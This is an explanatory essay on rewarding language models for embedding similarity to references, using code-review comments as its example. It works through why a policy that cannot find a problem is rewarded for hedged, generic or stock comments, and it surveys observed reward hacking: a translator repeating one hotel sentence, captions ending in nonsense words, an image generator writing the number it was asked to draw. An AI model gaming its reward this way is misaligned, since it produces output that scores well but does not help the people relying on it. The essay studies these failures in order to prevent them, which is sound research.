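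o3-mini compared CoRAL's comments with the fine-tuned baseline's across 1,000 pairs, and chose CoRAL's in 70 per cent and the baseline's in 25 per cent, with 5 per cent ties. CoRAL won 55 per cent of its comparisons with DISCOREV, an earlier system from the same lead author, and lost 39 per cent. The developers had retrained DISCOREV on CodeLlama-7B so that both systems used the same underlying model.

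The developers also judged 100 of the pairs themselves and agreed with o3-mini on 76 per cent. About 37 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Kappa here is (0.76 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 0.62, which most researchers would call substantial agreement.

These results support the repair reward. The paper states that the developers chose the CrystalBLEU version for the comparison because it had done best on BLEU, and it gives no usefulness result for the similarity-trained version. That version might also have won most of its comparisons, but its median BLEU was closer to the baseline's than to the CrystalBLEU version's, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply to it. CoRAL therefore shows that training can raise the embedding similarity of review comments, but not whether programmers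 would find the resulting comments more useful.

### Translation and headlines

Researchers had tried similarity rewards on other kinds of text well before CoRAL. *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation* (Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata, 2019) fine-tuned BERT to estimate how similar two sentences are in meaning, then used those estimates to reward a translation model. The model's BLEU score rose above that of a baseline without reinforcement learning. BLEU was not the reward, but it also measures closeness to the reference translation. The translation model was of an older type than today's language models.

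*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea with a current model and a stronger comparison. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, briefly on 5,000 examples so that it could produce usable Tibetan. They then used GRPO to train it on the remaining examples, about 90,000 for translating between Tibetan and Chinese and 15,000 for writing Tibetan headlines.

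Their reward passes the cosine similarity s through a threshold τ, which they set at roughly the level the model reaches after the brief fine-tuning:

- R = 0 if s ≤ τ
- R = (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

If the threshold τ is 0.56, texts with similarities of 0.30 and 0.50 both get a reward of 0, a similarity of 0.78 gets 0.5, and a perfect match gets 1. The threshold is meant to keep the policy from learning from differences between poor outputs, but it also means that improving a poor output earns no reward until its similarity passes τ.

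Stretching the remaining scores matters here because there is a second reward, which is 1 when the output stays in the right language and 0 when it mixes languages. If similarity were the only reward, stretching would have no effect in GRPO, as explained in the first section. The total reward is 1.5R plus the language reward. Zhang and colleagues added the language reward because their encoder handles both Tibetan and Chinese and can give a high score to text that mixes them.

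After GRPO, the average similarity of the translations had risen from 0.56 to 0.72 and their BLEU score from 0.40 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. A harder test is whether the reward does better than ordinary fine-tuning on all the same data:

| Measure | Translation: fine-tuning | Translation: similarity reward | Headlines: fine-tuning | Headlines: similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with reference | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
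| Embedding similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Share of comparisons won (GPT-5.2 as judge) | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test, average score | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

For translation, fine-tuning produced higher embedding similarity than rewarding the model for it did, and the LLM judge also preferred the fine-tuned model's translations. For headlines, the judge preferred the similarity-trained model. This difference would make sense if tolerance for different wording matters more when a text has many acceptable versions, because a headline can vary more than a translation, which has to follow its source closely. Review comments are more like headlines in this respect.

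The similarity-trained model also kept more of its ability to read Chinese, especially after translation training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rewarding meaning instead of exact wording, and to GRPO's limits on each update. But a model that changes less usually forgets less, whatever its reward, and their experiment doesn't separate this effect from the other two. The GRPO run made one pass over the data, while full fine-tuning made three, with a learning rate (the setting for how large each weight change is) 40 times as high.

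The paper also concludes that BLEU is a worse reward than embedding similarity, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the language reward included in both cases, training on similarity gave translations with an average similarity of 0.72, and training on BLEU gave 0.64. But the first model was trained on the quantity being measured, so its higher score doesn't show that its translations were better. A third run, with all three rewards, reached only 0.62. Adding the similarity reward to the BLEU reward oddly lowered similarity, so differences of this size may partly reflect how the rewards were weighted or chance variation between runs.

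### Explanations and legal answers

Explanations are closer to review comments, because a good explanation has to give a reason and can do so in many ways. *Shaping Explanations* describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions from the entrance examinations for Italian medical schools. The references were step-by-step explanations that tutors had written for each question. The GRPO reward summed four parts: similarity to the tutor's explanation, a correct final answer, the required format, and the presence of some written reasoning before the answer.

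The similarity part corrects for the high cosines among unrelated explanations. It takes the cosine between the model's explanation and the tutor's, subtracts the cosine between the model's explanation and an average embedding for the dataset, and multiplies the difference by four. An explanation with cosines of 0.85 and 0.70 scores 4 × 0.15 = 0.60, while a bland one with cosines of 0.78 and 0.76 scores 0.08. The correction differs from one explanation to the next, so GRPO doesn't cancel it as it would a constant, and it lowers the relative reward of text that resembles every explanation about equally.

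Three LLM judges then compared the different models' explanations for logical soundness, clarity, completeness and focus, without being told which model had written which. The results are Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. ROUGE-L, one of the rewards in the comparison, measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

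| Explanation reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Similarity | 1554 |
| Similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| LLM judge | 1481 |
| None (baseline model) | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the similarity-trained model would win about 62 per cent of comparisons with the baseline and about 57 per cent with the ROUGE-L model. The judges' preferences were not part of the reward, so this is independent evidence of improvement. However, a model trained on more textbooks, without reinforcement learning, also reached an Elo rating of 1504, nearly as high as the ROUGE-L model's.

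The gain was in the explanations, not the answers. On a set of reasoning questions, the models trained with the similarity, ROUGE-L and LLM-judge rewards answered 58.1, 58.0 and 58.0 per cent correctly. All three were also rewarded for correct answers, which may account for much of their lead over the baseline's 46.5 per cent. The paper acknowledges that the similarity reward could be gamed in ways its developers did not foresee.

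A study of Thai legal questions shows more directly what the similarity reward contributes. Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for Thai Legal Question Answering with Efficient Semantic-Similarity Rewards*, trained models to answer from retrieved sections of law and cite the relevant ones. Every GRPO run rewarded correct citations. The runs differed in how they rewarded the text of the answer, and one did not reward it at all. GPT-4o then graded the answers against reference answers. Coverage is the share of the reference's content that the answer includes, and consistency is high when the answer doesn't contradict the reference. These are the results for one model, OpenThaiGPT1.5:

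| Reward for the answer text | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| LLM judge | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Adding the similarity reward thus raised coverage by 0.17 on a measure that wasn't used as the training reward. GPT-4o's grades depend on the reference answers, so they measure agreement with those answers rather than legal correctness. Training with the similarity reward was also up to 2.5 times as efficient as training with an LLM-based reward.

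The study covered two other models, and in all three the similarity reward gave higher coverage while the LLM-judge reward gave higher consistency. For Qwen2.5, similarity training raised coverage from 0.59 to 0.72 but lowered consistency from 0.84 to 0.82. This fits the finding that encoders detect a statement's subject better than they distinguish the statement from its opposite. A legal answer that covers the right points but reverses one of them could still score well.

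The gains were less reliable on a harder set of tax questions that differed from the training data. On these questions, similarity training lowered coverage for two of the three models, in one case from 0.34 to 0.25. Scores varied considerably between runs, so the exact sizes of the differences mean little, but the contrast with the familiar questions is clear. A code-review model trained this way could similarly improve on ordinary code changes but not on unusual ones.

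### A case where resemblance made models worse

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for long answers to general questions and instructions. One was BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual tokens in two texts instead of comparing one embedding per text. Another was PrefBERT, a small scoring model that the researchers trained for this purpose on about 19,000 examples, each rated from 1 to 5 for quality. PrefBERT processes the reference and the generated answer together and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

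In one of the paper's examples, BERTScore and PrefBERT rank two answers differently. A user asks for a 66-word petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. The first answer argues for 688 words that such a petition makes no sense, while the second supports the petition in 58 words. A person gave the first answer a 1 and the second a 4. BERTScore rated the first slightly higher, at 0.82 to 0.80, while PrefBERT rated the second much higher, at 0.82 to 0.45.

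The researchers used each reward to train two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the answers, and four of the researchers also rated the larger model's answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of answers rated 4 or 5.

| Reward | Smaller model, GPT-4 | Larger model, GPT-4 | Larger model, people |
|---|---|---|---|
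| None (starting model) | 39% | 53% | 38% |
| ROUGE-L | 9% | 41% | 42% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 48% | 41% |
| PrefBERT | 65% | 71% | 51% |

GPT-4's ratings of both models fell after BERTScore training, severely for the smaller one. People rated the larger model slightly better after the training, but the difference was five or six answers out of 150. The researchers describe many answers from the BERTScore and ROUGE-L models as generic. For instance, when asked to sort a list of AI technologies into categories, these models tended to define each technology without sorting them.

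Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that BERTScore and ROUGE-L gave too weak a signal, since the rewards changed little during training. A weak signal could explain a lack of improvement, but not the smaller model's fall from 39 per cent to 6.5. The quality of the references is a more likely cause. Many came from Reddit, where answers are often casual and sometimes wrong, and others came from an older language model. Models fine-tuned to imitate these references also did badly, with only about 14 per cent of their answers rated 4 or 5. The starting models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so becoming more like the references could well have made them worse.

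PrefBERT avoided this problem even though it used the same references. Unlike BERTScore, it processes both texts together and learned from quality ratings, but the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered more. Its gain also appeared in human ratings, which are independent of the reward.

The human ratings also give reason not to rely on LLM judges alone. GPT-4 gave one of its highest ratings to a model that was trained with a different reward and averaged 710 words per answer, but the human raters put that model near the bottom. The medical study relied entirely on LLM judges, and CoRAL's test had only 100 human checks.

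### How much does tolerance for paraphrase add?

The usual argument for embedding similarity is that word overlap is too crude to serve as a reward. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this by training models directly on BLEU. They used GRPO and 5,000 general instructions, choosing those on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. An LLM judge then graded the trained models on four benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores were as follows:

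| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | 45.9 |

BLEU came close to the learned reward model, which had needed a lot of human preference data. The run with random rewards shows that GRPO alone does not explain the gain. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing their source. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5 and 52.5 per cent of cases, so the improvement appeared in human judgements as well as in the trained score and the LLM judge's ratings.

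Chang and colleagues found that training on BERTScore, which compares embeddings, gave results comparable to training on BLEU, which compares words. One of their examples suggests that word overlap can be enough to identify the better answer. A user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer shares the figure 6.1 and the two language labels with the reference, so it scores higher on BLEU. In a long answer, correct facts and the required format often appear in the same words as in the reference, and GRPO needs only a ranking of answers to the same prompt.

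Review comments are harder for BLEU to score because they are so short, and in the running example BLEU ranked the reversed request above the sound paraphrase. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU did poorly in mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different, and requests for the same code edit can differ in much the same way. Jiang and colleagues' measurements on review comments also favoured embeddings. Tolerance for paraphrase therefore probably helps more with review comments than with long answers. The CoRAL paper doesn't include a version trained on the BLEU score of its comments, which could have tested this directly.

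*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training a model to repair code worked better when the reward measured how closely its repair matched a reference repair in meaning than when it measured textual similarity. A large language model scored the match in meaning, so the result supports judging meaning in general more than it supports embeddings. The developers also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero. This helped with textual similarity, whose low scores were unreliable, but not with the meaning-based score, whose low values still carried useful information. A threshold like Zhang and colleagues' may therefore help with some measures but discard useful information with others.

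The choice of references may matter more than the choice of measure. Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it agreed over 72 per cent of the time. With references from a very small model, it agreed 60.9 per cent of the time, less than the 65.1 per cent reached by always choosing the longer answer.

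This may also explain why BLEU succeeded here while ROUGE-L and BERTScore failed in the PrefBERT study. Chang and colleagues started from models without the extensive instruction training that the PrefBERT study's models had already received, so their models had more to learn from the references. A code-reviewing model's references are comments that reviewers wrote on GitHub, some as brief as "swallow?". CodeLlama-7B may have had much to learn from them, but a much stronger model might already write clearer comments than most of its references, and a similarity reward would then favor worse ones.

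## What scores best for a model that has not found the problem?

When the policy can't tell what is wrong with the code, the formula for a similarity reward suggests that the highest-scoring comment is one whose embedding lies in the middle of everything the reviewer might have written. The training results don't show whether this holds for actual review comments.

### Why the average comment wins

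The policy is never shown the reference comment, and training includes many similar code changes that received different comments. If the policy can't distinguish these cases, it will write the same kind of comment on all of them. The comment that gets the most reward is then the one with the highest average score against all the comments reviewers might have made.

Let f(y) be the embedding of the policy's comment y, scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity with a reference comment r is then simply the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, written f(y)·f(r). Averaging this score over all possible reference comments gives the same result as averaging their embeddings first and comparing once:

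expected reward = f(y)·m

Here m is the mean embedding of the comments a reviewer might write on this work, weighted by probability. The expected reward is the length of m times the cosine of the angle between f(y) and m, so it is highest when f(y) points in the direction of m, where it equals the length of m. That length is 1 if the reviewer could have made only one comment, and less if there are several possible comments and their embeddings point in different directions, because they partly cancel out.

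Suppose three reference comments are equally likely for the loop in the running example: a request to move the declaration, a warning that the program ignores decoding failures, and an objection to a variable name. Suppose also that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.3. A policy that picks one problem and happens to use the reviewer's words earns 1 if it picks the right problem and 0.3 if it doesn't, for an average of (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.53.

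The squared length of m is also 0.53, the average of the nine dot products among the three embeddings (three are 1 and six are 0.3), so the length of m is 0.73. A comment at the mean direction has a cosine of 0.73 with each reference comment, so it earns 0.73 whichever one the reviewer wrote. Only a policy that has found the problem can do better, up to a reward of 1.

A hedged comment is worded to be similar to several possible reference comments at once, such as "Can you tidy up this loop and check how it handles decoding?" When the possible problems are equally likely and equally similar, the score for guessing is always the square of the score for ideal hedging, so it is lower, because both scores are between 0 and 1. With two problems, guessing scores 0.65 and hedging scores 0.81. With ten, the scores are 0.37 and 0.61, so hedging gains relatively more as the policy becomes less certain.

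Hedging gains almost nothing when the policy assigns one problem a high probability. If it gives the declaration 80 per cent and the other two problems 10 per cent each, naming the declaration scores 0.86 and ideal hedging scores 0.87. The reward favours finding the problem where the policy can learn to find it. Hedging raises the score mainly on cases that are hard for the policy, which are also the ones where a vague comment helps the programmer least.

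GRPO preserves this preference in the example. Suppose the policy writes four comments on the loop. Three each name a different problem, and the fourth hedges. Their scores are 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.73. The comment that matches the reference has an advantage of 1.40, the two wrong guesses have −0.95 each, and the hedged comment has 0.50. Over many similar code changes, each specific comment is right a third of the time and averages −0.17, while the hedged comment gets 0.50 every time. Training therefore makes hedging more likely, even though a specific comment scores highest in every group.

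### Can a real comment be average?

The argument assumes that some sentence has an embedding near the mean direction of the three embeddings. This may be false, because a policy can only write text and there may be no text with such an embedding. The match doesn't have to be exact, though. In the example, a sentence beats a guess if its embedding's cosine with the mean direction is above 0.73, an angle of less than 43 degrees.

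*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes choosing by average similarity as picking the medoid, the most central member of a set. If the three specific comments in the example were the only ones available, the policy would gain nothing by preferring any of them, because they are equally central.

Differences in wording make hedging more attractive. A policy that knows the problem earns 1 only if it also hits on the reviewer's phrasing. As Jiang and colleagues' examples showed, even equivalent comments can have cosines well below 1. Suppose, then, that two reviewers who describe the same problem have a cosine of 0.6, while comments on different problems stay at 0.3. The expected scores become:

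- 0.40 for guessing one of the three problems in a typical reviewer's words
- 0.60 for naming the right problem in a typical reviewer's words
- 0.63 for a hedged comment at the mean direction
- 0.77 for naming the right problem in the most central wording

With these numbers, an ideal hedge scores slightly higher than a correct comment from a second reviewer. A model that has found the problem can still score highest, but only by phrasing it the way reviewers usually do. The reward could therefore make even correct comments more uniform.

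### Averaging in text generation

Researchers have studied the same mathematics in minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, where a language model writes many candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the others. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) describes this as scoring each candidate by its expected similarity to likely outputs. *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) saves computation by replacing groups of outputs with their average embeddings. With a single group, this is the same as replacing the many comparisons with f(y)·m. The replacement is approximate in that paper, because its similarity score is only roughly linear, but it is exact for the cosine of unit embeddings.

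Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding carries the same danger as a similarity reward, though it averages over the model's own outputs instead of reviewers' comments. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, warn that the winning output may fall between groups of good answers. In one of their examples, a customer whose router keeps disconnecting writes to a support service. The prompt asks the model for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, and forbids mixing the two. Standard MBR picked a reply that mixed them, with three quick repair steps followed by a line to send to the store.

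They also explain the effect with numbers on a line that form two clusters. If the penalty for an answer is its squared distance from the true value, the best answer is the average, which lies between the clusters, where there are hardly any values. If the score instead falls off quickly with distance, the best answer is inside the larger cluster. The squared distance between two unit embeddings is 2 − 2s, where s is their cosine, so maximising average cosine is the same as minimising average squared distance. A plain similarity reward therefore also favours an answer between the clusters.

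To see how often this matters for real text, Eikema and colleagues took 3,000 prompts and had a model write 25 responses in each of several categories, such as questions and offers, or lists and tables. The overall winner was also the winner within its own category in 36.3 per cent of cases when the similarity measure was BERTScore, and in 48.3 per cent when it was BLEURT, a measure trained on human ratings. Including other categories therefore often led to the choice of a response that was not the best of its kind. The model wrote each response for a single category, so these winners were not necessarily mixtures, and the experiment does not show how often a vague compromise would win if one were available.

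### Does a threshold stop hedging?

The obvious response is to reward only close matches. In the formula from Zhang and colleagues' Tibetan experiments, a similarity s above a threshold t earns (s − t)/(1 − t), and a lower similarity earns nothing.

In the three-problem example, a wrong guess has a similarity of 0.3. Once t is at least 0.3, it earns nothing, and guessing averages 1/3 because the policy is right a third of the time. The reward for hedging falls steadily as t rises:

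| Threshold t | Name one problem | Hedge between two | Hedge between all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Hedging between all three problems scores higher than naming one, but only while t is below about 0.60. Hedging between two remains slightly better than naming one until t reaches about 0.61. In the GRPO group described above, a threshold of 0.7 lowers the hedged comment's advantage from 0.50 to −0.41.

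The right threshold depends on how similar the possible comments are. If their pairwise cosine were 0.5 instead of 0.3, hedging between all three would score best until the threshold t reached about 0.72. Cosines around 0.5 are plausible because comments on the same few lines of code share much of their subject matter, but a developer would have to measure them for the encoder in use.

A high threshold also makes rewards scarce early in training. Zhang and colleagues generated eight outputs per prompt. If each output has a 5 per cent chance of passing the threshold, all eight fail about 66 per cent of the time. Every similarity reward in the group is then zero, so the group provides no training signal about meaning. CoRAL's comments had an average similarity of 0.18 before reinforcement learning. If no scores were negative, at most 30 per cent of those comments could have reached 0.60, and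 the true share was probably much lower.

Setting the threshold near the level reached after fine-tuning, as Zhang and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. But for CoRAL that threshold would be about 0.18, too low to discourage hedging at all in the example. A developer could start with a low threshold and raise it as the policy improves, but by then the policy may have learned to hedge and stopped producing the specific comments that a higher threshold would reward.

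Eikema and colleagues tested a similar cut-off for choosing among finished outputs, replacing low similarities with a small constant or zero. It increased the share of chosen outputs that were also the best in their category, but by less than two methods that took the categories into account. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, it raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3 to 90.0 per cent for single questions but lowered it from 71.3 to 70.0 per cent for longer exchanges. These tests covered only selection, and training with a cut-off might give different results.

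Even a perfect threshold would only make the model guess instead of hedge. As t approaches 1, only an exact match earns any reward. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that MBR with exact matching amounts to majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. The best output for a model that hasn't found the problem would then be the comment reviewers most often write about code of this kind.

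### Five ways to score without finding the problem

Hedging between specific problems takes some knowledge of the code. Other routes to a high score take less:

| Route | Example | What the policy needs to know about the work | How far a KL penalty restrains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic comment | "Could this be simpler?" | Almost nothing | Least |
| Commonest complaint | "Please add a test for this." | What kind of work it is | Little |
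| Reviewers' tone and length | A short, polite question | Nothing | Little |
| List of possible problems | "Check the declaration, the error handling and the names." | Roughly what the work contains | Moderately |
| String that exploits the encoder | A meaningless repeated word | Nothing | Strongly, if the string is unnatural |

A generic comment would fit many pieces of work and identifies no problem in this one. It can still lie near the mean direction, because reviewers' comments share a subject and a style. For example, a policy could call many functions "unnecessarily complex", the complaint in Ben Sghaier and colleagues' example, without examining them.

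Suppose 20 per cent of the starting model's comments on a code change are generic, and training makes the policy write only these, in the same proportions as before. The KL divergence for a whole comment is then the natural logarithm of 1/0.2, or 1.6. With a coefficient of 0.02, the KL penalty is about 0.03, much less than the 0.20 that ideal hedging gained over guessing in the example. If the policy instead always wrote a string that the starting model would write once in a trillion attempts, the divergence would be 27.6 and the penalty 0.55. A larger coefficient would make the penalty for generic comments exceed the gain, but it would also penalise the policy for learning to write specific comments that the starting model seldom writes.

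Fine-tuning makes this worse, because it teaches the starting model to write the generic remarks that occur among real reviewers' comments.

The most common complaint is more specific and may often be right. A policy that asks for a test whenever a change adds a function has learned a real pattern in reviewers' comments. It has to recognise the kind of change, but not check whether a test already exists. If the starting model makes this complaint on 10 per cent of such changes, making it every time incurs a penalty of 0.05 at the same coefficient. Most cases in the RevAgent data concerned refactoring, so advice to restructure the code would usually match at least the kind of issue the reviewer raised.

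Matching the reviewers' tone and length raises similarity on every code change, and fine-tuning has already taught the policy most of this style. The benefit should fade under GRPO, which scores each comment relative to the others in its group, so the style gives no advantage once all of them sound like a reviewer's.

A simple way to hedge a comment is to list several possible problems. An encoder that averages over tokens should place a list of three problems roughly in the middle of the three separate comments. A list is more useful than a vague remark because one of its items may be the real problem, but the programmer has to check the others. Under the example's assumptions, the similarity between a list and the one comment that matches it is 0.73 with three items and 0.61 with ten, so each further item weakens the match.

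Rewards that count matches lack this limit. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding their model for covering the human's criticisms led it to write too many. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trains a model to name emotions, found that predicting more emotion words raised the chance of a match, so it added length penalties. A KL penalty also discourages lists to some extent. If the starting model stops after one criticism 95 per cent of the time, the penalty for always adding a second is at least 0.06 at a coefficient of 0.02.

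### Texts that are close to many others

Strings that exploit an encoder are possible partly because some texts are close to unusually many others. Researchers call such texts hubs, and the effect hubness. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, studied hubness in the type of encoder that CoRAL uses. They listed the ten nearest neighbours of every text in a collection, then counted how many lists each text appeared in. The average is necessarily ten, but most texts appeared rarely and a few appeared very often.

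They measured this imbalance by its skewness, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution. The skewness for four widely trained encoders ranged from 6.6 to 11.5 on a collection of newsgroup posts, but was only about 2 on news articles and on questions and answers from Yahoo. Hubness therefore depends heavily on the texts, and none of these were review comments.

Hubness is related to the argument about the mean. Nielsen and Hansen cite earlier work showing that points near the centre of a data set tend to become hubs, at least when the data form a single cluster. A comment near the centre of all review comments would also have a high average similarity to them. The two properties differ, because hubness counts only the closest neighbours. If every reviewer's comment had ten close paraphrases, a bland comment could have the highest average similarity and still never be among the ten nearest neighbours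 of any reviewer's comment.

Some of the largest hubs in the newsgroup posts were empty or contained only spaces, but this probably isn't evidence that an encoder can place an empty comment close to real ones. Of the 268 such texts in the collection, ten were neighbours of more than a hundred texts each and 252 were neighbours of none. An encoder would probably give blank texts nearly identical embeddings, making them one another's nearest neighbours. A search for the ten nearest neighbours of any blank text may therefore have returned the same ten blanks.

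Attackers can also create hubs on purpose. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes attacks on document search in which a planted text ranks highly for many queries, including attacks confined to a single topic. A policy could come across such a text by chance, because it samples so many texts during training.

Research on decoding language from brain recordings shows that text can score well without containing any information about its source. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored four fixed phrases against the sentences that people had heard. "I don't know" got a BERTScore of 0.80 and "the the" got 0.87, although almost none of the words were correct. A published decoder that used real brain recordings had a reported score of about 0.84. BERTScore compares individual tokens, so these figures don't carry over to sentence embeddings. Still, the best-scoring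 output for a model with no information about the source may be meaningless. A KL penalty would restrain such output, but a fluent filler such as "I don't know" scores nearly as well and would be harder to suppress.

*The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) deals with this problem by feeding its decoders noise in place of brain signals and reporting only the improvement over that baseline. Its measures include the cosine between text embeddings. For a review model, similarity to reviewers' comments on other code changes serves as the baseline, as suggested earlier. If those changes resemble the one under review, such as other loops that decode data, the baseline will also include the most common complaint about that kind of code.

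## What gaming has been observed, and how was it detected?

The best-documented cases of gaming a similarity score come from translation, image captioning, image generation and emotion recognition, and none involves a reviewer model trained on embedding similarity. The results for CoRAL's similarity-trained version neither show nor rule out gaming, because a model could raise both average similarity and BLEU by using reviewers' stock phrases more often. In the nearest case, Wang and colleagues' model for judging chatbot answers earned more reward in training while doing worse on benchmarks, but its reward counted matching criticisms instead of comparing embeddings.

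### One sentence for every reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on several automatic measures to compare how well each guides training. After ordinary supervised training, each model produced 12 candidate translations per sentence, and further training made the higher-scoring ones more probable. One measure was BLEURT, which takes a translation and a reference and predicts how a person would rate the translation.

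The English-to-German model trained on BLEURT began producing much the same output for many different inputs. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, it wrote one German text about a hotel's good location and helpful staff 689 times and an almost identical text 386 times, which together made up 36 per cent of its translations. BLEURT scored the text 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a".

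The other measures revealed the collapse. The table shows how four scores changed from the end of supervised training to when the measure used as the reward peaked.

| Trained on | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +1.7% | −15% | −3% | +13% |

COMET, another learned measure, also takes the original sentence into account. A fall of more than 100 per cent means the score became negative.

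Yan and colleagues trace the hotel text to the translation data, which contained many similar hotel reviews. The model could therefore produce such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data also came partly from translation corpora. Training with BLEURT caused no such collapse in models that translated into English, so whether the measure fails can depend on the data.

BERTScore didn't collapse in any of the languages, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because training on BERTScore changed the model very little. The English-to-German model reached its best BERTScore after 100 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT.

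Two fixes worked. One added the usual supervised loss to the BLEURT objective, which kept the model close to the reference translations word by word. The other trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together. The researchers checked for repetition by calculating the entropy of the model's output, which is higher when the model writes many different sentences. The reference translations had an entropy of 11.55, about the maximum for 3,003 sentences. Training on BLEURT alone reduced it to 6.58, the entropy of 96 equally common sentences, and adding BERTScore restored it to 11.55.

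A cosine reward has some protection against this extreme because an encoder gives each text a single embedding, which can't be close to references that point in different directions. BLEURT and PrefBERT lack this protection because they process both texts together, so they can give one text a high score against very different references. By the formula in the previous section, a fixed comment's average cosine can't exceed the length of the mean reference embedding. For one comment to average 0.87, the references would need an average cosine with one another of at least 0.87 squared, or 0.76. A generic or hedged comment can still score fairly high.

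### Captions that end in nonsense

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes an experiment that also based its reward on the cosine of two embeddings. The model wrote captions for photographs. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it gives a photograph and a caption similar embeddings when the caption fits. The reward was 2.5 times the cosine between the photograph's embedding and the caption's, or zero if the cosine was negative, so it didn't depend on any human caption.

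| Training | CLIP score | CIDEr | Right image found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP reward and grammar reward | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

CIDEr measures word overlap with human captions. The last column gives the share of captions for which a search program ranked the right photograph first. The CLIP reward raised the CLIP score by 0.10, which corresponds to cosine similarity rising only from about 0.30 to 0.34, while CIDEr fell by 90 per cent.

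The captions usually began with accurate details and ended in strings of unconnected words. Captions for a picture of elephants and a picture of a man cycling past a train both ended with "motion stance ear stance", though "ear" had no connection to the second picture. The paper attributes such errors to CLIP's training, which never required its text encoder to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

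To fix this, the developers damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained the text encoder to estimate whether a caption was intact. Adding that estimate to the reward removed most of the nonsense and restored much of the overlap with human captions. People preferred the repaired model's captions to the supervised model's by 49 per cent to 42, with the rest tied. They did not rate the version that produced the nonsense.

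For review comments, the closest equivalent would be a sensible request followed by words that move the comment's embedding towards those of typical comments. A KL penalty like CoRAL's, which the captioning reward lacked, should discourage such an unnatural ending, and a grammar check would catch it. Neither would do much about a generic comment such as "Could this be simpler?"

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

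*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used BERTScore to train an image generator. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described the picture. The reward was the BERTScore recall between the prompt and the description, which is high when the description covers everything in the prompt. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures came to match the prompts much better.

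When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write that number in the picture, and LLaVA's description gave the written number instead of the number of animals shown. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues noticed this by looking at the pictures, and they don't report how often it happened. They had no general remedy, so for each training method they hand-picked the last saved version of the model from before the pictures got worse.

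This trick worked because the prompt was both the generator's instruction and the reference for the reward. A review policy can't use it, because it never sees the reference comment. The risk from the second model applies more to review policies. In CoRAL's repair reward, a repair model processes the policy's comment before the program calculates a score, so the policy could learn wording that affects the repair model in ways that wouldn't help a programmer. No one has reported this for CoRAL.

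### Lists of synonyms

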